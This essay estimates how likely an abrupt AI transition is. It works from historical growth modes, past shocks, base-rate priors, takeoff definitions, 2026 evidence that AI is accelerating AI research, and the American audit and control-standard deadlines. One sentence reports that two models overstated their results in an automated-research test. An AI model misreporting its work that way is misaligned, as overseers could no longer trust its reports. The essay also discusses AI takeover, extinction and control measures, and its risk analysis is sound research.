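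### Farming and industry

Almost no invention has changed the growth rate of the whole world economy. Hanson (1998) looked for the exceptions in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, which models two million years of estimated world output as a series of periods of steady growth. The model has three growth modes: foraging, farming and industry. It is the source of the doubling times that Bostrom quotes in *Superintelligence*. In the model, the change to industry is still under way, so the economy has not yet reached the industrial pace of one doubling every 6.3 years.

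To let the data show how sharp each change was, Hanson combined the old and new parts of the economy as

output = (old^*a* + new^*a*)^(1/*a*).

Under this formula, overall growth is a weighted average of the two growth rates, and the new part's weight is new^*a* / (old^*a* + new^*a*). A larger *a* makes the change sharper. The best-fitting *a* was 2.4 for the change to farming and 0.094 for the change to industry. Once the new part is ten times the old, it therefore has more than 99 percent of the weight in the change to farming, but only 55 percent in the change to industry. Hanson attributes this difference to farmers and hunters competing for the same land, while industry and farming helped each other.

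In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, a 2008 article, Hanson adds that each change took much less time than output had previously needed to double. He puts the change to farming at a few millennia and the change to industry at a few centuries. If "a few" means three, the comparison looks like this:

| Change | Earlier doubling time | Length of the change | Length as a share of earlier doubling time |
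|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging to farming | 224,000 years | 3,000 years | About 1% |
| Farming to industry | 909 years | 300 years | About 33% |

So the pattern is striking for farming but fairly loose for industry, and two cases are very few from which to predict a third. Hanson nevertheless calculates that if another change were as gradual by this measure as the industrial one, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of the first noticeable departure from normal growth.

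When Hanson fitted the model using only data up to 1900, it predicted that output would grow 22-fold by 2000, but output grew 37-fold. A simpler version that added four exponentials together predicted 35-fold growth, but Hanson prefers the first version. That version puts the halfway point of the change to industry at 2020, which implies that output should by then have been doubling about every 12 or 13 years. Growth in the 2010s averaged about 3 to 3.5 percent a year, which means doubling every 20 to 23 years, so either the change is even slower than the model implies or growth in the industrial mode is slower than it estimates.

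The early data are a bigger weakness. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel 2020) traces one widely used set of population figures for 10,000 to 400 BC to what seems to be a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Hanson's figures for the farming era draw on the same body of estimates, and he concedes in *Testing My Growth Model* that the data on foragers and early farmers are "pretty poor".

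For foragers, the average growth rate is more certain than the claim that growth was steady. If there were about 10,000 people two million years ago and 4 million when farming began, the population doubled between eight and nine times, or about once every 230,000 years. Halving the starting figure would add only one doubling. But these two figures don't show whether growth was steady in between. *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers so different?* describes archaeological growth estimates far below those for recent foragers, as one would expect if populations repeatedly grew fast and then crashed. Farming populations may not have grown steadily either. Skeletons from European cemeteries, analyzed in *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe*, suggest about 720 years of growth after farming reached a region, followed by nearly 1,000 years with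 little change.

Garfinkel mainly criticized a rival theory, that growth has accelerated continuously as the economy got larger. He found little evidence for it before the Industrial Revolution and considers a one-time change at least as plausible. A supporter of the theory replied that it needs fewer assumptions than three separate growth modes and more closely fits the data after 1500, which are better. The dispute affects how much warning to expect. If growth accelerates continuously, people should see it speeding up well before it becomes extreme, whereas a new mode could begin in a part of the economy too small to affect the total. Hanson gives science as a possible example. The number of scientific journals was doubling every 15 years from about 1750, when world output took roughly a century to double. Hardly anyone then could have known that the economy would later grow at that pace.

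Farming also arrived in some places faster than the world average. *Demographic interactions between the last hunter-gatherers and the first farmers* (Cortell-Nicolau, Rivas and colleagues, 2025) reports that the frontier of farming in southern Scandinavia stood still for more than a thousand years from about 5200 BC. After about 4000 BC, farming spread rapidly north as far as central Sweden, and ancient DNA indicates that migrating farmers brought it. The change may still have taken several generations in any one place. In the paper's simulations, farmers who start with a tenth of the foragers' numbers usually take up to 400 years to outnumber them, though under extreme assumptions farmers can do so in 40 or 50. The foragers had dealt with farmers to their south for centuries before the frontier moved, but they could not have predicted from the long standstill when it would end.

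## What the rates imply for an abrupt AI transition

For shocks as different as plague, conquest, failed harvests and bank runs, the test is whether warning time plus onset time is shorter than response time.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Warning time | Onset time | Response time | Too fast? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sri Lanka, tsunami, 2004 | None | 20–40 minutes | Years | Yes |
| York, Black Death, 1349 | About 10 months | Months | 30 years or more | Yes |
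| Mexico, smallpox, 1520 | None | Months | 284 years | Yes |
| Mexico, Spanish conquest, 1519–1521 | Up to 1½ years | 21 months | Weeks | No |
| Amazonian societies, around contact | None | About 50 years | Never, without outside help | Yes |
| Central Europe, hunger after Tambora, 1816–1817 | None | About 1 year | 9–14 months | Borderline |
| Western Samoa, influenza, 1918 | None | Under 4 weeks | About 4 weeks | Yes |
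| United States, Depression, 1929–1933 | Weeks at most | 3½ years | More than 3 years | Borderline |
| United States, financial crisis, 2008 | 13 months | 9 months | 4–29 days | No |
| Countries outside China, COVID-19, 2020–2021 | About 7 weeks | About 11 months | Weeks for isolation, over a year for vaccinating most people | Depends on the countermeasure |

The tsunami harmed only a coastal strip, so it does not count as civilization-wide. Of the other nine cases, four left no time to adapt, two left some, and three could be classified either way. The share that left no time is therefore between 44 percent (4 of 9) and 78 percent (7 of 9).

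The Amazonian societies had by far the longest available time in the table, but it was still too short. The United States had 22 months in 2008 and needed less than one month. So the verdicts depend at least as much on response time as on the speed of the shock.

Nine cases with good records are not a random sample. The table also inflates the share by leaving out shocks that people prevented, such as influenza in American Samoa. The verdict on the Aztecs is open to dispute, because they could have attacked the Spaniards within weeks of their landing, but only if they had understood what the Spaniards would do.

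### Three ways to count

The strictest definition counts only global events that killed at least 10 percent of humanity within one year. There is no clear case in the last 2,000 years. Statisticians often handle a count of zero with a Jeffreys prior, named after the statistician Harold Jeffreys, which in effect adds half an event to the record:

rate = (events + ½) / years = 0.5 / 2,000 = 0.025 percent a year.

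The estimated rate is one event every 4,000 years, or 0.025 percent a year. The true rate could be higher, but if it were 0.15 percent a year, the chance of 2,000 years without an event would be e^(−3), or about 5 percent. So 0.15 percent is a reasonable upper limit. Observer selection hardly affects these estimates, because most people would survive such an event and could record it.

The estimate could triple depending on the death toll of the Black Death, which is uncertain. The epidemic lasted about seven years. If it killed 27 percent of humanity, as in Steinhardt's table, it might have killed a tenth in its worst year. The count would then be one, and the rate would be 0.075 percent. If it killed 10 percent in total, which is Fabiano's figure, no single year would come close to a tenth.

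Rates are much higher for single societies. Epidemics struck recently contacted Amazonian societies about every seven years, and half of those epidemics killed at least 18 percent of the population within a year. A typical society therefore suffered a loss that large about once every 14 years. That is a risk of 7 percent a year, nearly 300 times the global rate. These were small groups with no earlier exposure to the diseases, so few other societies can have faced a risk this high.

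The rate also depends on whether we count shocks to one particular society or to any society. A country's risk of a systemic banking crisis is only about 1.5 percent a year, but that amounts to roughly three new crises a year worldwide.

| What counts | Record | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Global event that kills 10% of humanity within a year | None in 2,000 years | 0.025% a year, probably below 0.15% |
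| Epidemic that kills at least 18% of one Amazonian society within a year | One every 14 years | 7% a year |
| Large shock that leaves a society no time | 4 to 7 of 9 cases | 44–78% of large shocks |

### Years, doublings or inventions

Counting years makes sense for volcanic eruptions, which happen at the same rate whatever people do, but it makes less sense for dangers that people create. For those, a forecaster could count doublings of world output, on the theory that new dangers come with economic growth, or could count inventions.

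World output has doubled about ten times in 2,000 years. It doubled roughly twice by 1750, at the farming era's pace, then perhaps twice more by 1900, about five times in the twentieth century, and once since.

For inventions, Freitas-Groff listed past technologies that a reasonable person might once have feared would end humanity. None of them did. With a Jeffreys prior, the chance that the next such invention will be the exception is

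1 / (2*n* + 2),

where *n* is the number of harmless ones so far. Freitas-Groff's results imply about 81 separate inventions, or nine if similar ones count as a single category. None of these inventions killed a tenth of humanity within a year either, so the same formula works for that threshold.

| Clock | Past record without an event | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|
| Years | 2,000 | 0.025% per year, or 0.6% over 25 years |
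| Doublings of world output | About 10 | 5% per doubling, or about 6% over 25 years at recent growth rates |
| Threatening inventions | 81 | 0.6% per invention |
| Categories of threatening invention | 9 | 5% per category |

The same history gives a risk of 0.6 percent if shocks are counted per calendar year, and nearly ten times that if they are counted per doubling of world output. The gap would widen if AI sped up growth. In a year when world output doubled, the rate per doubling would give a risk of 5 percent, 200 times the calendar rate.

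With only nine or ten past cases, most of the estimate comes from the half-event that the prior adds. Nine harmless categories are weak evidence about the next one. If each had carried a 40 percent chance of ending humanity, the chance of surviving all nine would have been about 1 percent.

Freitas-Groff again had to choose between measuring time in years and in computation when using the extinctions that followed the spread of humans. About two-thirds of the world's genera (groups of related species) of very large animals died out, but over tens of thousands of years. If AI changed the world no faster than early humans did, almost none of that loss would occur in its first decade. If the amount of thinking is what matters, time should be measured in computation. Freitas-Groff estimated about a 25 percent chance that within ten years AI would do as much computing as all humans had done up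 to those extinctions, which turns the 67 percent loss into a ten-year risk of about 17 percent. Over fifty years, measuring by computation gives the full 67 percent, while measuring by years still gives roughly zero. Freitas-Groff gave the two measures equal weight.

Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive also depend on whether we count years or effort. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* describes a 2021 estimate based almost entirely on how long and how hard people had tried to build AI without success. It counted effort from 1956 and put the chance of human-level AI at 8 percent by 2036 and 20 percent by 2100. Even if people have in some sense been trying for 10,000 years, success in the coming decades need not look very unlikely, because research and computing have grown so fast that those decades would still contain a large share of all the effort ever made.

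Measuring an abrupt AI transition requires more than one timescale. The pace of AI progress may depend on computing and research effort, but legislatures, courts and training colleges still mostly run on calendar schedules. If research becomes ten times as fast and lawmaking doesn't speed up, lawmakers will need as long as before to respond but have less time to do it.

### Why a yearly rate is the wrong number

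The rate of sudden global catastrophes, 0.025 percent a year, combines how often large shocks begin with the share that come too fast for people to adapt. People who already expect an AI transition need only the share to estimate how likely it is to be abrupt, because the annual rate would understate that chance.

Karnofsky gave about a 50 percent chance that AI would bring a "qualitatively different future" by 2060. From the end of 2026 to 2060, the calendar rate adds up to 0.85 percent. Both numbers can hold only if the chance that the transition is too fast, given that it happens, is at most about 1.7 percent. Nothing in the table of cases supports a figure that low. The calculation treats "too fast" as killing a tenth of humanity within a year, though a transition could be too fast without killing anyone.

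Steinhardt's extra 10 percentage points for AI are also a combined figure, covering both whether a catastrophe comes and how many people it kills.

The historical record only loosely limits the chance that an AI transition would leave no time to adapt. Between 44 and 78 percent of the large shocks in the table left no time to adapt, but those shocks all did serious harm, and an AI transition might not. Between 8 and 24 percent of technologies have made a large jump at some point, but most of those jumps hurt nobody. A starting estimate from about 5 to 50 percent seems defensible.

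### Priors for extinction

Freitas-Groff's 2023 survey is the most thorough attempt to draw priors for AI from past cases, but it measures how bad the outcome would be rather than how fast it would come. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at a superhuman level.

| Reference class | Lowest | Highest | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
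| Species that met a much more intelligent or newly capable one | 0 | 67% | 6.7% |
| Past inventions that seemed threatening | 0.6% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Serious defects in products such as cars and drugs | Almost 0 | 59% | 2.3% |
| Harm from AI systems so far | 0 | 0.10% | 0.07% |
| Known threats such as asteroids and biological weapons | 0 | 0.06% | 0.005% |

(The figures are for a period of fifty years.)

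The top row gives a range largely because the rate can be averaged over different numbers of species. Half of all very large animal species died out soon after people arrived. But humans are one of eight species of great ape, and Freitas-Groff knows of no other that has driven a species to extinction. Averaged over all eight, the share is 6 percent, and over about 450 species of primate it is 0.1 percent.

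Freitas-Groff's range of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 for extinction by 2070 comes from combining these classes in different ways. The type of average alone can change the result by a factor of more than 100. An ordinary average across the classes is about 4 percent because a few high figures dominate it. A geometric average, which gives more weight to very small figures, is about 0.03 percent.

Freitas-Groff also estimated that AGI might come to control 5 to 60 percent of humanity's resources, a range much higher than the figures for extinction. Freitas-Groff calls the whole exercise rough and expects readers to adjust it.

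None of these figures measures speed. Humanity could die out in 2069 after forty years of clear warnings, or it could lose control of its institutions in a month and survive. The 1 in 6 figure is therefore not an estimate of the chance that a transition will be too fast to adapt to.

### The same evidence from two starting points

Suppose one forecaster starts with a 5 percent chance that an AI transition would be too fast to adapt to, equivalent to the 19-to-1 odds against a quick collapse used earlier for empires. Another starts at 50 percent, near the low end of the range in the table of cases. Both then learn that research at a leading AI company has doubled in speed.

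They can update with Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × (chance of this evidence if the transition will be too fast / chance of it if not).

Suppose they agree that the news is three times as likely if a too-fast transition is coming. They multiply their odds of such a transition by 3. Later they learn that most firms are still slow to adopt AI, which they consider twice as likely if there will be time to adapt, so they divide those odds by 2.

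| | Cautious forecaster | Worried forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5% (1 to 19) | 50% (1 to 1) |
| After the news about research | 14% (3 to 19) | 75% (3 to 1) |
| After the news about adoption | 7% (1.5 to 19) | 60% (1.5 to 1) |

Each piece of news moves the worried forecaster's estimate by more percentage points than the cautious forecaster's, but it changes both forecasters' odds by the same factor. They still end far apart, even though they agree about the evidence. To reach 90 percent from their starting points, the worried forecaster would need two independent pieces of evidence as strong as the news about research, and the cautious one five.

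It is hard to tell whether pieces of evidence are independent. If several newspapers report the same finding, it should change the odds only once. If people take their starting odds from different reference classes, the quickest way to narrow their disagreement may be to argue about the classes, as Yudkowsky and Hanson did.

### Fast and slow takeoff

In 2018, the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a definition of takeoff speed that forecasters can check against world output. In a slow takeoff, output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. In a fast takeoff, the one-year doubling comes first.

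To double in four years, the world economy would have to grow about 19 percent a year, compared with roughly 3 percent in recent decades. Even a slow takeoff, defined this way, would therefore be the fastest economic change in history.

In a later discussion, Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff at about 30 percent. This was a personal judgment rather than an observed frequency, and he made it before the current generation of AI systems.

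The definition of a fast takeoff has been met before, over much longer periods. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) found two times when output doubled in some number of years without first doubling in four times as many. Output doubled in the 1,000 years from 4000 to 3000 BC, having never before doubled in 4,000 years or less. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the start of farming, and probably had not done so in any earlier period of 24,000 years. Estimates for such early dates are very rough, so better data could easily overturn both cases. Still, the two cases make it harder to rule out a fast takeoff on the grounds that it has never happened.

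Yudkowsky rejected the picture behind the definition. He expected growth to stay near 5 percent a year until an AI system suddenly killed everyone, so economic statistics would give no warning. If an AI transforming the solar system within days counts as a doubling of output, he would agree that no four-year doubling comes first.

A milder objection is that gradual progress in AI could still produce a sudden jump in output. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* argues that AI might barely affect the economy until it was almost able to transform it. A reply to that essay tests the idea with a simple case in which AI can do any work a person can, so total output is human output plus AI output. Suppose human output is 100 and grows slowly.

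| AI output grows each year by a factor of | AI output when the first one-year doubling begins | Total output in that year | Growth over the four years before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | From 200 to 400 | Slightly more than double |
| 10 | 12.5 | From 112.5 to 225 | About 27 percent |

If AI output triples each year, the takeoff is just slow enough to meet Christiano's definition. If it grows tenfold, the takeoff is fast, although AI has followed a smooth curve throughout. (The four-year figures assume human output grows by 3 percent a year.)

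Even a slow takeoff could leave too little time. Countries around the Indian Ocean needed about six years to complete a tsunami warning system after the UN ordered one. If a safeguard against AI took that long and work began only when growth reached 19 percent, a four-year doubling would be over before the safeguard was ready. A fast takeoff might leave enough time if the safeguards already exist. Christiano's definition can show how much warning economic growth would provide, but judging whether that is enough also requires knowing the response time.

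### The pace of AI in 2026

On some tests, AI improved extremely quickly in 2026. In March the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar environments. People could solve every environment, but the best models then scored under 1 percent. In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent with the standard setup and 100 percent with one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

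Anyone who took the March score as a sign that AI had far to go had eight months to correct the mistake. But a jump in a test score is not itself a shock, and the speed of a transition depends more on whether AI is accelerating the research that produces better AI.

The strongest evidence that AI is speeding up its own development comes from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. METR spent 11 weeks examining the AI company Anthropic between August and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance. Faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year.

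The size of the acceleration is less certain. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how it analyzed the benchmarks, and the estimate fell to 1.4 times when it included other companies' models. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning because, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

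Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October that its work had not accelerated significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, The News International reported. The situation may have changed within weeks, or he may have been using the term for any help that AI gives its developers.

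Results from direct tests of automated research were less impressive. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published on 7 October, Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method to match a recent human one they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they had already been exposed to the method. Epoch AI also gave six models 11 tasks from its staff's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, conclude that AI could "not yet" replace the staff.

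These findings are compatible because AI can make human researchers much faster without being able to replace them. Given a large acceleration at one company, none reported at another, and poor results in independent research, multiplying the odds of a too-fast transition by a factor between 1 and 3 seems justified. That would put the cautious forecaster at 5 to 14 percent and the worried one at 50 to 75 percent.

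The time left to adapt depends heavily on whether the pace of AI progress keeps rising. Suppose a dangerous ability was six years away at the old pace. If the pace doubled and then held steady, the ability would be three years away. If the pace started at double and then doubled every year, it would be about 19 months away.

One measure has already sped up more than that. METR tracks the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person. *METR Time Horizons* calculated early in 2026 that this length was growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It forecast that the pace would slow again in 2026 or 2027. Task length isn't economic output, so the tenfold figure doesn't mean a fast takeoff has begun.

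The abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure as they grow, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). If tests can no longer distinguish strong models from much stronger ones, people will lose warning time even if progress stays smooth.

### Audits and standards by the calendar

The American government and the main AI companies began organizing a response in the autumn. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) are taking part, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The table lists the main steps beside the evidence on AI's pace.

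| Date | Pace of AI | American response |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Best models score under 1% on ARC-AGI-3 | |
| 15 July | Anthropic's models may already have crossed an early-warning threshold | |
| 29 September | | Companies sign a voluntary accord with the president |
| October | Google DeepMind reports no marked speed-up; Epoch AI's models fall far short of human researchers | White House task force adopts its charter |
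| 5 November | METR reports that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled | |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra scores 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with an adapted setup | |
| 3 December | | Task force and companies set deadlines |
| 31 December | | Companies due to have hired outside auditors |
| January 2027 | | Control standards and board reviews due |

Gold (2026) reported the charter in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, and Stan (2026) gives the December and January deadlines in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. According to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026), the task force also has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so that report is due around the end of January.

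If companies meet the deadlines, they will have auditors about three months after signing the accord, and they will have minimum control standards by 31 January, about four months after signing. That is faster than most of the responses in the table of cases but slower than the 2008 rescue, when the Treasury could use money and powers that already existed.

But hiring an auditor doesn't avert any harm. The response is complete only when someone can find a dangerous system and stop it. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) notes that the accord is nonbinding, so an auditor who finds a problem may only be able to ask a company to act, whereas American Samoa's governor could order a ship to wait offshore. Auditors will also need access to the evidence, and METR's experience suggests that they may be unable to publish much of what they see.

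The public can learn of a warning long after the companies could have seen it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR published that judgment on 5 November, 113 days later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that the acceleration in AI progress is much clearer when the data include Anthropic's unreleased models. From the public models alone, one could still argue that the rate of progress had barely changed.

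We can't yet tell whether AI passes the test, because nobody knows when serious harm would begin or how long it would take to peak. Mowshowitz quotes a forecast by Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and found that AI could plausibly do nearly all of the company's research by the end of 2027. If so, governments and companies would have about 11 months to make the control standards work after they are due. That is about the time between the first report of COVID-19 and the first vaccination in Britain, and about a sixth of the time it took to finish the Indian Ocean's tsunami warning system.
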